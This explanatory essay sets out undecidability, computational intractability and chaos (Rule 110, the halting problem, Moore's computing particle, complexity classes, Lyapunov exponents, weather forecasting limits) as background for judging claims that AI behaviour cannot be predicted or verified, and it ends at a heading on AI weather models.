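# Undecidability, chaos and computational irreducibility, and what each implies for predicting AI

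## What it means to predict or to verify a program's behaviour

Computer programs and many physical systems follow fixed rules, yet it can be impossible or impractical to predict what they will do, for four separate reasons. A class of questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. It is intractable when an algorithm can answer every question in principle, but the time or memory needed in the worst case grows too fast to be practical. A system is chaotic when it stays within bounds but nearby starting states typically separate exponentially fast, so a small error in measuring the present soon spoils the forecast. A process is computationally irreducible, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, when nobody can compute its later states substantially faster than by running its steps.

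All four appear in arguments about artificial intelligence, some of which conclude that nobody can anticipate what an advanced AI system will do, or prove that it will behave well. Judging such arguments requires a few concepts from the theory of computation and a clear idea of what a question about future behaviour means.

### Turing machines, dynamical systems and cellular automata

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares with one symbol in each, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a table that lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes an example with two states,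 here called A and B. In state A the machine writes 0, moves right and enters B. In state B it writes 1, moves right and enters A. Started in state A on a blank tape, it writes 010101 and so on for ever.

Turing's model has an endless tape and unlimited time, which no real computer has, so that nothing counts as impossible merely because memory or time ran out. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. If they are right, a proof that no Turing machine can do something applies to every computer anyone could build.

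A dynamical system is more general. It is a set of states with a rule that takes each state to the next. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a given start. Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel, in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, treat a Turing machine as one example, where "state" here means the whole configuration, tape and head together. The solar system, observed once a day, is roughly another example. A language model that always picks the most likely next word is also a dynamical system. Its state is the text so far, and its rule adds a word to that text.

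Cellular automata are dynamical systems that a person can run with pencil and paper. The state is a row or grid of cells, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and its neighbours'. The same rule applies to every cell. In the simplest interesting case there is a single row, each cell holds 0 or 1, and only the two adjacent cells count as neighbours. A cell and its neighbours can then form eight patterns, and a rule has to assign a 0 or a 1 to each, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is the one that Wolfram's numbering scheme labels Rule 110:

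| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number comes from the bottom row: 01101110 is 110 in binary. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, condenses the table into two changes. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Every other cell keeps its value. Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the first three steps are:

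```
start    0 0 0 0 1 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 1 0
step 2   0 0 1 1 1 0
step 3   0 1 1 0 1 0
```

At each step, the 0 just left of the leftmost 1 has the pattern 001, so it becomes 1. Nothing spreads to the right, because the 0 just right of the rightmost 1 has the pattern 100 and stays 0. At step 3, the middle cell of the three 1s has the pattern 111 for the first time and becomes 0. The next two rows are 11111 and 110001. Longer runs, such as those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, show regular patterns mixed with stretches that look disorderly.

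Researchers care about Rule 110 because it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting state it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The idea goes back to Turing, who designed a single machine that can imitate any other, given that machine's table in code on its tape. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) carries the idea over to other systems by quoting the physicist Charles Bennett, who calls a dynamical system universal if one can program it, through its initial conditions, to perform any digital computation. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, and Cook published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. The proof needs a special starting row, which *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) describes as having the input in the middle, one fixed pattern repeating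 forever to its left and another repeating forever to its right. The proof does not cover a row with only finitely many 1s, such as the one above.

Once a system is universal, more elaborate rules don't expand the set of computations it can perform, as Wolfram explains on his site, Wolfram Science. Any hard question about what a computer program will do therefore has a counterpart about how a row of 0s and 1s changes when it is repeatedly updated using an eight-entry table.

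### Determinism and predictability

Rule 110 is deterministic because the present row fixes every later row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* applies the term more widely, calling the world deterministic if the way things are at one time fixes, as a matter of natural law, the way things go thereafter. Determinism does not guarantee predictability, though it is easy to infer one from the other. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged that inference when he wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature and could analyse all of it.

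Real forecasters lack both the data and the computing power that Laplace imagined, and each lack causes a different problem. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives an example of each. Forecasting a chaotic system far ahead would require knowing its starting state with infinite precision. The other example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given Turing machine ever stops. No algorithm gives the right answer for every machine, even with a complete and exact description of the machine.

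Predictability does not require determinism either. Even if coin tosses are pure chance, the share of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly lie between 49.5% and 50.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for finite forecasters like us. That seems right, and it means that knowing a program only follows rules is not enough to tell whether anyone can predict what it will do.

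### What a question about the future has to state

A question about future behaviour is well posed only when it specifies which systems it covers, which property it concerns, how far ahead the prediction must reach, how precise the answer must be, and how accurately the present state is known. "Is Rule 110 predictable?" therefore has no answer as it stands. Rule 110 is perfectly predictable when it starts from a row of 0s, for example, because that row never changes.

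The range of systems matters because undecidability is a property of classes of questions. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, say 0. The little machine that writes 010101, started on a blank tape, is an instance (one particular system with one particular input), and for it the answer is obviously yes. A yes-or-no question about a single instance is never undecidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Zwirn and Delahaye make a similar point about speed. In their account, the fastest program for one finite result is always something like an instruction to print that result. Asking whether an algorithm exists, or how much computation it needs, is informative only when the same algorithm has to handle many cases.

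A property is a yes-or-no statement about a system's behaviour, such as "it never outputs 7". Two properties of the same system can differ greatly in how hard they are to check. For example, when Rule 110 starts from a single 1, the pattern reaches the cell 1,000 places to the left at exactly step 1,000, because its left edge advances by one cell per step. Checking whether that cell holds a 1 at step 2,000 takes much more work, and the obvious way to do it is to work out the rows. Some properties also need an exact definition before they can be checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the question of whether a digital source can be trusted, which no algorithm can address until someone defines "trusted" in computational terms.

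A question about a program's behaviour can cover a fixed number of steps or all of future time. Wolfram (1984) proposed in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* that one class of cellular automata is probably universal, and the properties he inferred to be undecidable concerned its behaviour over infinite time.

Whether something can be predicted depends on how precise the prediction must be. Anyone can predict today that the temperature in Paris will be above freezing at noon on a given day next July, though nobody can predict it to within one degree.

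Prediction also requires knowledge of the present state. Suppose an observer knows only 101 adjacent cells of a Rule 110 row. Each new value depends on both neighbours, so the stretch that the observer can be sure of may shrink by one cell at each end with every step. After 50 steps only the middle cell is certain to be computable, and after 51 steps there may be none, even though the observer knows the rule perfectly and makes no mistakes. Delvenne and colleagues build this limitation into their definition of universality. They ask whether at least one state in a given starting set ever reaches a given target set, where a finite number of bits describes each set, rather than what happens from one exact starting state. They prefer this partly because nobody can prepare a physical system in an infinitely exact state. Their definition agrees with the classical one for Turing machines but is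 new for cellular automata, where they note that there was no consensus on the old one.

Removing the time limit from an easy question about a program can make the question undecidable. Cook gave a recipe for converting any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110. From that row, the pattern 01101001101000 eventually appears if the Turing machine halts, and never appears if it does not. For any row the recipe produces, it is easy in principle to check whether the pattern appears within the first 1,000 steps, by computing 1,000 rows and looking. (The rows are infinitely long, but both ends repeat, so a finite amount of work covers them.) But no algorithm can correctly determine for every such row whether the pattern ever appears, because that algorithm would also solve the halting problem. This is true even though the class of systems, the pattern and the yes-or-no form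 of the answer are the same, and the starting row is still known exactly. Someone who keeps computing rows will find the pattern if it is going to appear, but if it has not appeared after a billion steps, it may still appear later.

Deciding whether a Turing machine halts can be easy if we consider only a narrower class of machines. For example, a machine with no halting instruction in its table never halts on any input, and we can tell this by reading the table.

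### Prediction and verification

Reading the table this way is an example of verification, which means proving that a system has a stated property. Prediction means saying what a system will do before it does it, to a stated precision and over a stated time. Either is possible without the other, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose a program asks its user for a finite row of 0s and 1s, surrounds it with 0s, runs Rule 110 for 1,000 steps and prints the number of 1s after each step. Nobody can predict today what it will print tomorrow, because nobody knows what the user will type. Even someone who knew the row would have no obvious way to find the thousandth number except to run the 1,000 steps. But the program never prints a negative number, because it prints only counts, and a count starts at zero and goes up. This argument covers every possible row and doesn't require running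 the program. It is a very simple proof by invariant, which shows that no step can take a system out of some set of acceptable states.

It is also possible to predict a program's behaviour without verifying it. Someone with a faster computer and the same starting row can predict all 1,000 numbers without proving anything about what a longer run would print. A forecaster who is right about a system 999 times in 1,000 may be very useful, but has not ruled out the remaining case.

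A proof also covers only the system, surroundings and property that its premises describe. Suppose the programmer had stored the count in the common eight-bit format that runs from −128 to 127. On most machines, adding 1 to 127 in that format gives −128, so the program would print a negative number for a row with 128 ones. The short proof would be wrong about this program because it relies on a fact about counting and ignores how the program stores the count. The proof can be repaired if the count is stored in 64 bits, because the pattern widens by at most one cell per step, so the count would still be far below the limit after 1,000 steps from any row that a person could type.

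## Undecidable questions and questions that only cost too much

### Why no program decides halting

A program that solved the halting problem would take the text of any program, together with an input, and always report correctly whether that program stops on that input or runs for ever. The proof that no such program exists is short. Suppose somebody has written one and called it `halts`. Then anybody can write a second program, `contrary`, which takes the text of a program `p` as its input:

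```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) is "yes":
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

Here `halts(p, p)` checks whether `p` stops when its input is its own text. A program can take its own text as input, just as a program that counts characters can count its own. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops for ever if `halts` reports that it will stop, and stops if `halts` reports that it will loop for ever. Either way `halts` is wrong, but we assumed it was right about every case, so no such program can exist. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* quotes Bennett's one-sentence version, in which a computer able to predict its own halting could be set to halt only when it predicted that it wouldn't.

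Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) examine this attribution in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Turing's result concerned the slightly different problem of whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, but each problem converts easily into the other.

The proof needs `halts` to be a single algorithm that always gives a right answer. If it may also answer "don't know", it can do so about `contrary`, and the contradiction disappears. The proof also needs `halts` to handle all programs, including `contrary`, which contains a copy of `halts`. A checker that only has to handle programs without loops or other repetition can always answer "yes", because they all stop. Finally, the question has to cover unlimited time. Suppose `halts` only had to determine whether a run stops within a million steps,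 and did so by simulating a million steps. Then `contrary`, run on itself, would spend more than a million steps on the simulation, get the answer "no", and stop. That answer would be correct, because the run took more than a million steps.

Several arguments about AI rely on Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of halting to almost every property of what programs compute. Suppose a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't. Then no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

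### What the theorem leaves open

None of this makes the question undecidable for any particular program, since some trivial program prints the right answer. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, gave the example of a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. Whether it halts was always a decidable question, but a very hard one, and nobody knew the answer when he wrote. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later, after it had been open for three and a half centuries, so we now know that the machine runs for ever.

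For some machines, though, a given set of axioms is not enough to prove whether they halt. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a program can list every theorem that follows from them. A system is sound if it never proves a falsehood. For any sound system that can express statements about Turing machines, someone can build a machine G that lists the system's theorems and halts if it finds the theorem "G never halts". (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own text.) If G halted, the system would have proved the false statement that G never halts. So G never halts, and the system cannot prove this. The argument is closely related to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

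"Unprovable" here means unprovable in a particular system. The argument above proves that G never halts, assuming the system is sound. A stronger system that has this assumption as an axiom can prove the same thing, but someone can then build a new G for that system. This problem arises only for machines that never halt, because when a machine does halt, a record of the run proves it.

Undecidability also doesn't limit forecasts with a deadline. Running a program for N steps answers any question about its first N steps, though the run may take too long if N is large.

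### Moore's particle

Moore's main result in 1990 was that a single particle moving in three dimensions can carry out any computation. He started from the horseshoe map, a standard example of chaos, which stretches a region of the plane, folds it and lays it back over itself. Some points never leave the region. Each of them has a label, an endless row of 0s and 1s running in both directions from a mark in the middle. The digits to the right of the mark fix one coordinate and the digits to the left fix the other, with digits further from the mark having less effect. Applying the map once moves the row one place past the mark.

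Predicting t steps ahead therefore takes roughly t digits of the starting state, which is why small errors matter so much. But someone who has the digits can simply read off the prediction, because the digit that will be at place i after t steps is now at place i + t. Moore called the horseshoe chaotic but not complex.

He then added a little rewriting. In what he called a generalized shift, each step replaces a few cells around the mark according to a finite table, and then shifts the row left or right by an amount that also comes from the table. This is enough to imitate a Turing machine. The row holds the machine's tape, with the internal state inserted just before the scanned symbol. For the two-state machine described earlier, which writes 010101 and so on for ever, the first two steps look like this, with a full stop for the mark and a dash for each blank square:

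```
start      ... - - - . A - - - ...
rewrite    ... - - - . 0 B - - ...
shift      ... - - 0 . B - - - ...
rewrite    ... - - 0 . 1 A - - ...
shift      ... - 0 1 . A - - - ...
```

Short codes of 0s and 1s can stand for the letters and blanks, so every configuration of the machine becomes a row of 0s and 1s, which corresponds to a point in a square. Shifting the row stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other. Rewriting a few cells moves a block of the square. The machine's table becomes a map that cuts the square into finitely many blocks, then stretches, squeezes and moves each of them. If the table reads three binary cells, there are eight blocks. The points that encode rows leave gaps between the blocks, which allowed Moore to smooth out the map's jumps.

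The last step is to make a moving particle carry out the map. The particle flies upward at unit speed through a flat surface, and the two coordinates of the crossing point encode the row. Pairs of parabolic mirrors with a common focus do the stretching and squeezing by widening or narrowing a beam of parallel paths. Other mirrors steer the particle around to cross the surface again from below, at the point that encodes the next row. A finite number of mirrors is enough, one set for each block. Replacing the hard mirrors with smooth, steep hills of potential energy gives one particle moving in a smooth three-dimensional force field.

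When the machine is in a halting state, certain cells next to the mark have certain contents, so the crossing point lies in a particular region. Asking whether the machine halts is therefore the same as asking whether the particle ever crosses the surface inside that region, and no algorithm answers that correctly for every starting point. Measuring the start more accurately doesn't help, because the question is undecidable even for starting points whose coordinates are exact fractions, such as those given by a tape with only finitely many written symbols. Unlike a forecaster of the horseshoe, who runs out of digits, a forecaster of Moore's particle can have all the digits and still lack a method that is sure to finish. As with the pattern in Rule 110, simulation will eventually show that the particle reaches the region if it ever does, but waiting alone cannot show that it never will. Moore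 showed that it is also undecidable whether a trajectory is periodic, and even whether such a map is chaotic.

All of this depends on exact positions. Each tape square takes up at least one binary digit, so representing 100 squares on either side of the head takes at least 100 digits of each coordinate. If the surface is a metre wide, the hundredth digit corresponds to a distance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, metres, which is far smaller than a proton, at nearly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across. Any realistic noise would erase the digits that represent the squares farthest from the head.

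### Flows and billiard tables that compute

Later constructions moved the computation into other physical models. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes one from 2021, in which Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas designed a steady flow of an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, that simulates a Turing machine. Miranda illustrates it with a rubber duck drifting on the current. The duck reaches a certain region if the computation halts and never reaches it otherwise. The fluid fills a curved three-dimensional space, not ordinary space, whose geometry the researchers chose to suit the flow.

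*Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extends such a device to viscous fluids. It uses flows for which the viscous term in the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for viscous fluids, is exactly zero. Viscosity therefore doesn't damp the motion, and the same steady flow solves the equations whatever the viscosity. The flow repeatedly passes through a small disc, and the way points on the disc move between passes encodes the computation, much like the crossings in Moore's model. But the geometry is again specially constructed. The theorem takes a suitable curved space and changes how distance is measured in it, and the change is generally not small. The title of the university's announcement, UPC's *Fluids such as water, air and volcanic lava can have unpredictable trajectories*, goes well beyond the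 theorem, which is not about water or lava in any real container.

A construction with ordinary geometry followed in October 2026, in nine manuscripts among the AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released. According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it turns any Turing machine and input into a smooth force that stirs a viscous fluid, initially at rest. A marked particle in the fluid enters a fixed region if and only if the machine halts. The fluid fills a box in which anything leaving through one face comes back through the opposite one, and a variant uses ordinary unbounded space. The construction tailors the force instead of the geometry. For almost any flow, one can use the equations to calculate a force that would produce it, so the hard part is keeping the force well behaved, for example by making it constant after the first unit of time. Xie points out that the particle's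 position also has to be exact.

*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) reduces Moore's mirrors from three dimensions to two, which he had suspected might leave too little room for universal computation. The system is a flat table with fixed walls and one point-sized ball, which leaves each wall at the same angle at which it arrived. A single number between 0 and 1 encodes the Turing machine's tape and the position of its head. The head's position selects a small interval, and the symbols on the tape give the digits of a number within it. Each internal state of the machine has its own line segment on the table, and the ball crosses that segment at the point given by the number whenever the machine is in that state. For each transition, a corridor leads from one segment to another. Parabolic walls perform the shifts. A zigzag wall reads the scanned symbol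 by sloping one way where it is 0 and the other way where it is 1, which sends the ball into different corridors. If the machine halts, the ball hits the final wall at a right angle and retraces its path, so its trajectory is periodic; otherwise the path never closes.

The zigzag wall needs infinitely many segments, which get smaller without limit. When the head is ten squares to the right of its origin, the wall has about two million segments (2²⁰ for each of the two symbols). Each is 3⁻³² times as wide as the interval from 0 to 1. If that interval were a metre long, each segment would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres wide, roughly a third of the width of a proton. Miranda and Ramos suggest that similar undecidability may turn up in celestial mechanics, where near-collisions resemble bounces, but they present this as an analogy, not a theorem.

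They also point out that in a construction of this kind, the ball may compute nothing. Suppose a builder first finds out whether a machine halts, then places the walls so that the ball goes left if it does and right if it doesn't. Predicting the ball is as hard as the halting problem, but only because the builder has put the answer into the walls. To exclude such cases, Miranda and Ramos require the trajectory to reproduce the computation step by step, from starting points that have exact finite descriptions. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) makes a related criticism of the fluid work. The usual definition there requires only that a trajectory enter a certain region exactly when a machine halts, which is not the same as emulating a universal machine in the ordinary sense.

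Researchers built all these systems in order to compute, but undecidability also arises in a question that engineers ask about stability. In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide if a resting point is stable when polynomials with rational coefficients describe the motion. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (October 2026) proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that no algorithm can do this for a strong form of stability, in which every trajectory approaches the resting point and those that start nearby stay nearby. This is true even of cubic equations, provided there are enough variables. The question concerns all trajectories at once, whereas Moore's concerned a single trajectory from a carefully prepared start.

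As with halting, a search is guaranteed to confirm only one of the two answers. Shevchenko and colleagues note that every stable system in the class they studied has an algebraic certificate of its stability, so a long enough search will find it. If the system is unstable, the search never ends. For linear systems, the question is decidable.

Quanta Magazine reports a disagreement about how much such results matter. Undecidability requires something infinite, such as an endless tape or infinitely divisible space, while every object in a laboratory has finitely many parts. In principle, one could settle any question about such an object by listing all its configurations, so some researchers conclude that undecidability has little practical significance. Moore disagrees, and others point out that scientists need infinite models to understand finite things, such as when they treat the ocean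 as a continuous fluid. I doubt that a finite object is much easier to forecast in practice, because the list of its configurations can be impossibly long.

### Finite machines and the cost of an answer

A machine with no outside input has 2ⁿ possible states if everything that affects its next step is stored in n bits of memory. If it runs for 2ⁿ steps without halting, it must have been in some state twice. Each state determines everything that follows, so the machine will repeat the same cycle forever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore decides whether it halts.

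For n = 300, this means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. Three hundred bits can store about half a line of plain text. A computer that simulated 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, roughly 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe. So halting is decidable for machines with 300 bits of memory, but the method that proves this is too slow to use in the worst case.

Even when one method of answering a question is slow, another may be quick. A program that counts from 0 to 2³⁰⁰ − 1 and then halts takes about as long to halt as any 300-bit machine can, but anyone who reads it can tell immediately that it halts. Showing that a class of questions is intractable therefore requires a proof that every method is slow on some questions in the class.

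The time hierarchy theorem provides such proofs. It shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some problems are solvable in about n³ steps for questions of length n, but not in n² steps. Others are solvable in about 2ⁿ steps, but not in any fixed power of n. The proof puts a clock on `contrary`. Given a program of length n, run it on its own text for 2ⁿ steps. If it answers "yes" in that time, answer "no", and in every other case answer "yes". This takes somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps. No program that always answers within 2ⁿ steps can give the same answers, because it would have to disagree with itself about its own text. (The full proof also deals with the overhead of simulation.)

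This affects forecasts with a deadline. "Does this program halt within N steps?" is always decidable, but the question can be short even when N is enormous, since 2³⁰⁰ has only 91 digits. The theorem implies that no algorithm can answer all such questions in time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length.

### NP, coNP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources that solving them takes. The examples in this table, except the last, concern a program that finishes quickly on every input:

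| Class | What its problems have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length | Does the program output 7 on this input? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Does the program output 7 on at least one n-bit input? |
| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check | Is it true that the program never outputs 7 on an n-bit input? |
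| PSPACE | An algorithm solves them with memory bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes | Does this machine with n bits of memory ever halt? |

If some input makes the program output 7, that input is a short proof that the program can do so, and a single run checks it. The obvious way to prove that no input does is to try all 2ⁿ of them. Many safety properties have the form "it never does this", which is why coNP-completeness comes up in arguments about verifying AI. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The halting problem for machines with n bits of memory is complete for PSPACE.

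Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP, and every problem in those two classes is in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that this was still unproved on 24 November 2026. He put the probability that it is true at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow algorithms for some NP problems must be, then raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Four days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated the problem as unsolved. If P equals NP, then coNP equals P as well, and some algorithm answers the "never outputs 7" question in polynomial time. The hardness of NP and coNP problems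 is therefore a well-supported conjecture, unlike the result about deadlines, which has been proved.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these classes describe the worst case, and most instances in practice may be easy. Chip designers routinely solve NP problems with millions of variables, because real circuits have a structure that the hardest instances lack. A cipher, by contrast, is secure only if a typical, randomly chosen key is hard to find, so proving that some keys are hard to find is not enough.

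Universal computation can also be rare within a family of systems. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) concerns the maps that take x to ax(1 − x), a standard example in the study of chaos. The dynamics themselves produce universality only for a set of values of a with measure zero, so a value picked at random has probability zero of producing it.

Narrowing the class of systems can make an undecidable question decidable. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) gives the example of timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks attached. An algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton ever reaches a given state, and several verification tools rely on this. For broader systems that combine digital control with continuous motion, the same question is often undecidable, but researchers have worked out how much computation it takes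 to answer a version with a time limit.

Sometimes we can identify exactly which feature of a system makes prediction computationally hard. In *On the predictability of coupled automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied systems of identical automata under a common control, which sends them all the same signal at each step. The signal depends on how many automata are in each state, and each automaton's next state depends on its present state and the signal. They proved that prediction is easy if the control rule treats all the states alike, and hard if it doesn't. Suppose the states are red, green and blue. A rule that sends a special signal when more than half the automata share any one colour treats the colours alike, while a rule that sends it only when more than half are red treats red differently from the others.

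The first kind of rule makes prediction easy because it treats the colours alike, so the signal depends only on the sizes of the groups of automata that share a colour. Automata of the same colour get the same signal and change together from then on, so groups can merge but never split. The signal therefore stays the same until two groups merge, which can happen at most twice with three colours. Between mergers, every automaton follows one fixed table for three colours, which soon starts to cycle, so finding its colour a billion steps later takes little computation. If the rule singles out red, the signal can change whenever a group changes colour, and this shortcut no longer works. The line between easy and hard rules is sharp, but Buss and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every control rule, which side it is on.

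## Chaos and the growth of small errors

Buss and colleagues assumed that the forecaster knows the exact starting state of every automaton. Nobody knows the state of a physical system that well, and in a chaotic system even a tiny measurement error soon spoils the forecast.

Mathematicians call this property sensitivity to initial conditions. *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (Werndl, 2009) gives a standard definition. A system is sensitive if there is a fixed distance ε such that, arbitrarily close to any starting state, there is another state whose trajectory is at some time at least ε away from the first state's trajectory. The definition guarantees that the trajectories separate but doesn't specify how quickly, which a forecaster also needs to know.

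### The prediction horizon

The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) takes a number between 0 and 1 to another number between 0 and 1. If two starting values differ by a tiny amount δ, then after one step they differ by about δ times the steepness of the map at that point, which is |4 − 8x|. The next step multiplies the gap by the steepness at the next point, and so on. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average of the logarithms of these factors along an endless trajectory:

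```
λ = limit of (1/n) × ( ln|4 − 8x₀| + ln|4 − 8x₁| + ... + ln|4 − 8xₙ₋₁| )  as n grows
```

On average, then, a small gap grows to about δe^(λn) after n steps.

For this map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693, for almost every starting value. This follows from substituting x = sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any small error in it.

The prediction horizon is the time t at which the error reaches Δ, the largest error one can accept. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives:

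```
t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)
```

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so we can take δ to be 10⁻¹⁶. The error fills the whole interval when Δ is 1, which takes ln(10¹⁶)/ln 2, or about 53 steps. Each thousandfold improvement in measuring the start adds only about ten steps, because ln 1000/ln 2 is about 10, so the first one extends this to about 63. Even if the start were known to a hundred decimal places, the error would fill the interval after about 332 steps.

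The formula describes average growth, and Werndl warns against reading a positive exponent as steady growth over any finite time. For example, the starting values 0.5 and 0.501 become 1 and 0.999996 after one step, so the gap shrinks from 0.001 to 0.000004. It then grows about fourfold per step for a while, and by step 10 the two values are 0 and 0.73. The formula's estimate of ten steps for an initial error of 0.001 is about right here, even though the error shrank at first.

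### Exact starting states

Forecasters of the logistic map, like those of the horseshoe map, have an algorithm but lack enough digits of the starting value. Starting from exactly 1/3, the logistic map gives 8/9, 32/81 and 6272/6561, with no error. The fractions roughly double in length at every step, but a forecaster can use long decimals instead. Each step loses about one binary digit of accuracy, so 1,000 steps lose about 301 decimal digits. Someone who writes 1/3 to 320 digits, and keeps that many throughout, can get the thousandth value right to several decimal places. A laptop can do this in well under a second, but nobody can measure a physical quantity to 320 digits.

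With enough digits, an algorithm can also find the state of other chaotic systems at any given later time to any precision, provided their rules and starting state are computable. This doesn't settle questions about all of future time, such as whether Moore's particle ever reaches a certain region.

### What stays predictable

Ordinary forecasts work before the prediction horizon. If the logistic map starts between 0.300 and 0.301, its next value must lie between 0.840 and 0.842.

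The range of possible states is also predictable forever. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the logistic map never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. This is a proof by invariant, like the one about the program that prints counts, and it holds despite the map's sensitivity to its starting value.

Long-run averages are predictable too. For almost every starting value, repeated doubling spreads the angle evenly, so the trajectory spends a third of its time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4. A randomly chosen starting value has probability zero of being an exception, such as 0.5, which goes to 1, then to 0, and stays there. Werndl uses the term "physical measure" for a distribution that gives the share of time almost every trajectory spends in each region.

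### Lorenz's model and the weather

According to *The Fourth Decimal Place That Broke the Forecast* (stadolf.eth, 2026), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to extend a run of a 12-variable weather model in 1961, so he typed in numbers from a printout. The printout had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, an error of about one part in 4,000. This small error made the new results completely different from the old ones.

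In 1963 Lorenz published a much smaller model, which reduces a layer of fluid heated from below to three numbers:

```
dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = 28x − y − xz
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z
```

Here x describes how fast the fluid turns over, while y and z describe temperature differences within it. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, so a small error grows tenfold every 2.5 units on average. Yet trajectories that start nearby all approach the same set of states, the Lorenz attractor, which has zero volume. Mathematicians have proved this and shown that the attractor has a physical measure. We can therefore predict roughly where the state will stay and how often it will visit each part of that region, but not where it will be far in the future.

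The real atmosphere is harder to analyse, so researchers estimate its horizon from simulations. Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, put the practical limit for day-to-day weather at around 10 days. They found that a tenfold reduction in the error of the starting state would add up to five days, but much less for small features such as thunderstorms. By the horizon formula, a thousandfold reduction should then add up to 15 days. But in the simulations reported in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, a thousandfold reduction added only four or five days, nearly all of it from the first tenfold reduction.

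The formula fails because it assumes that small errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast features such as individual storm clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to larger scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take five days to spread through the largest scales, two and a half days through the next largest, and so on, with the time halving at each step down. The total can never exceed ten days, however small the scale at which the error begins. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect. Lorenz's three-variable model doesn't have this effect because it has no small scales.

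Kerry Emanuel told Penn State that the growth of small errors limits weather prediction to around two weeks, "even in principle". This limit applies to anyone whose knowledge of the atmosphere is at all imperfect. The two-week figure is less settled than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. They cite later experiments that found limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

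### AI weather models

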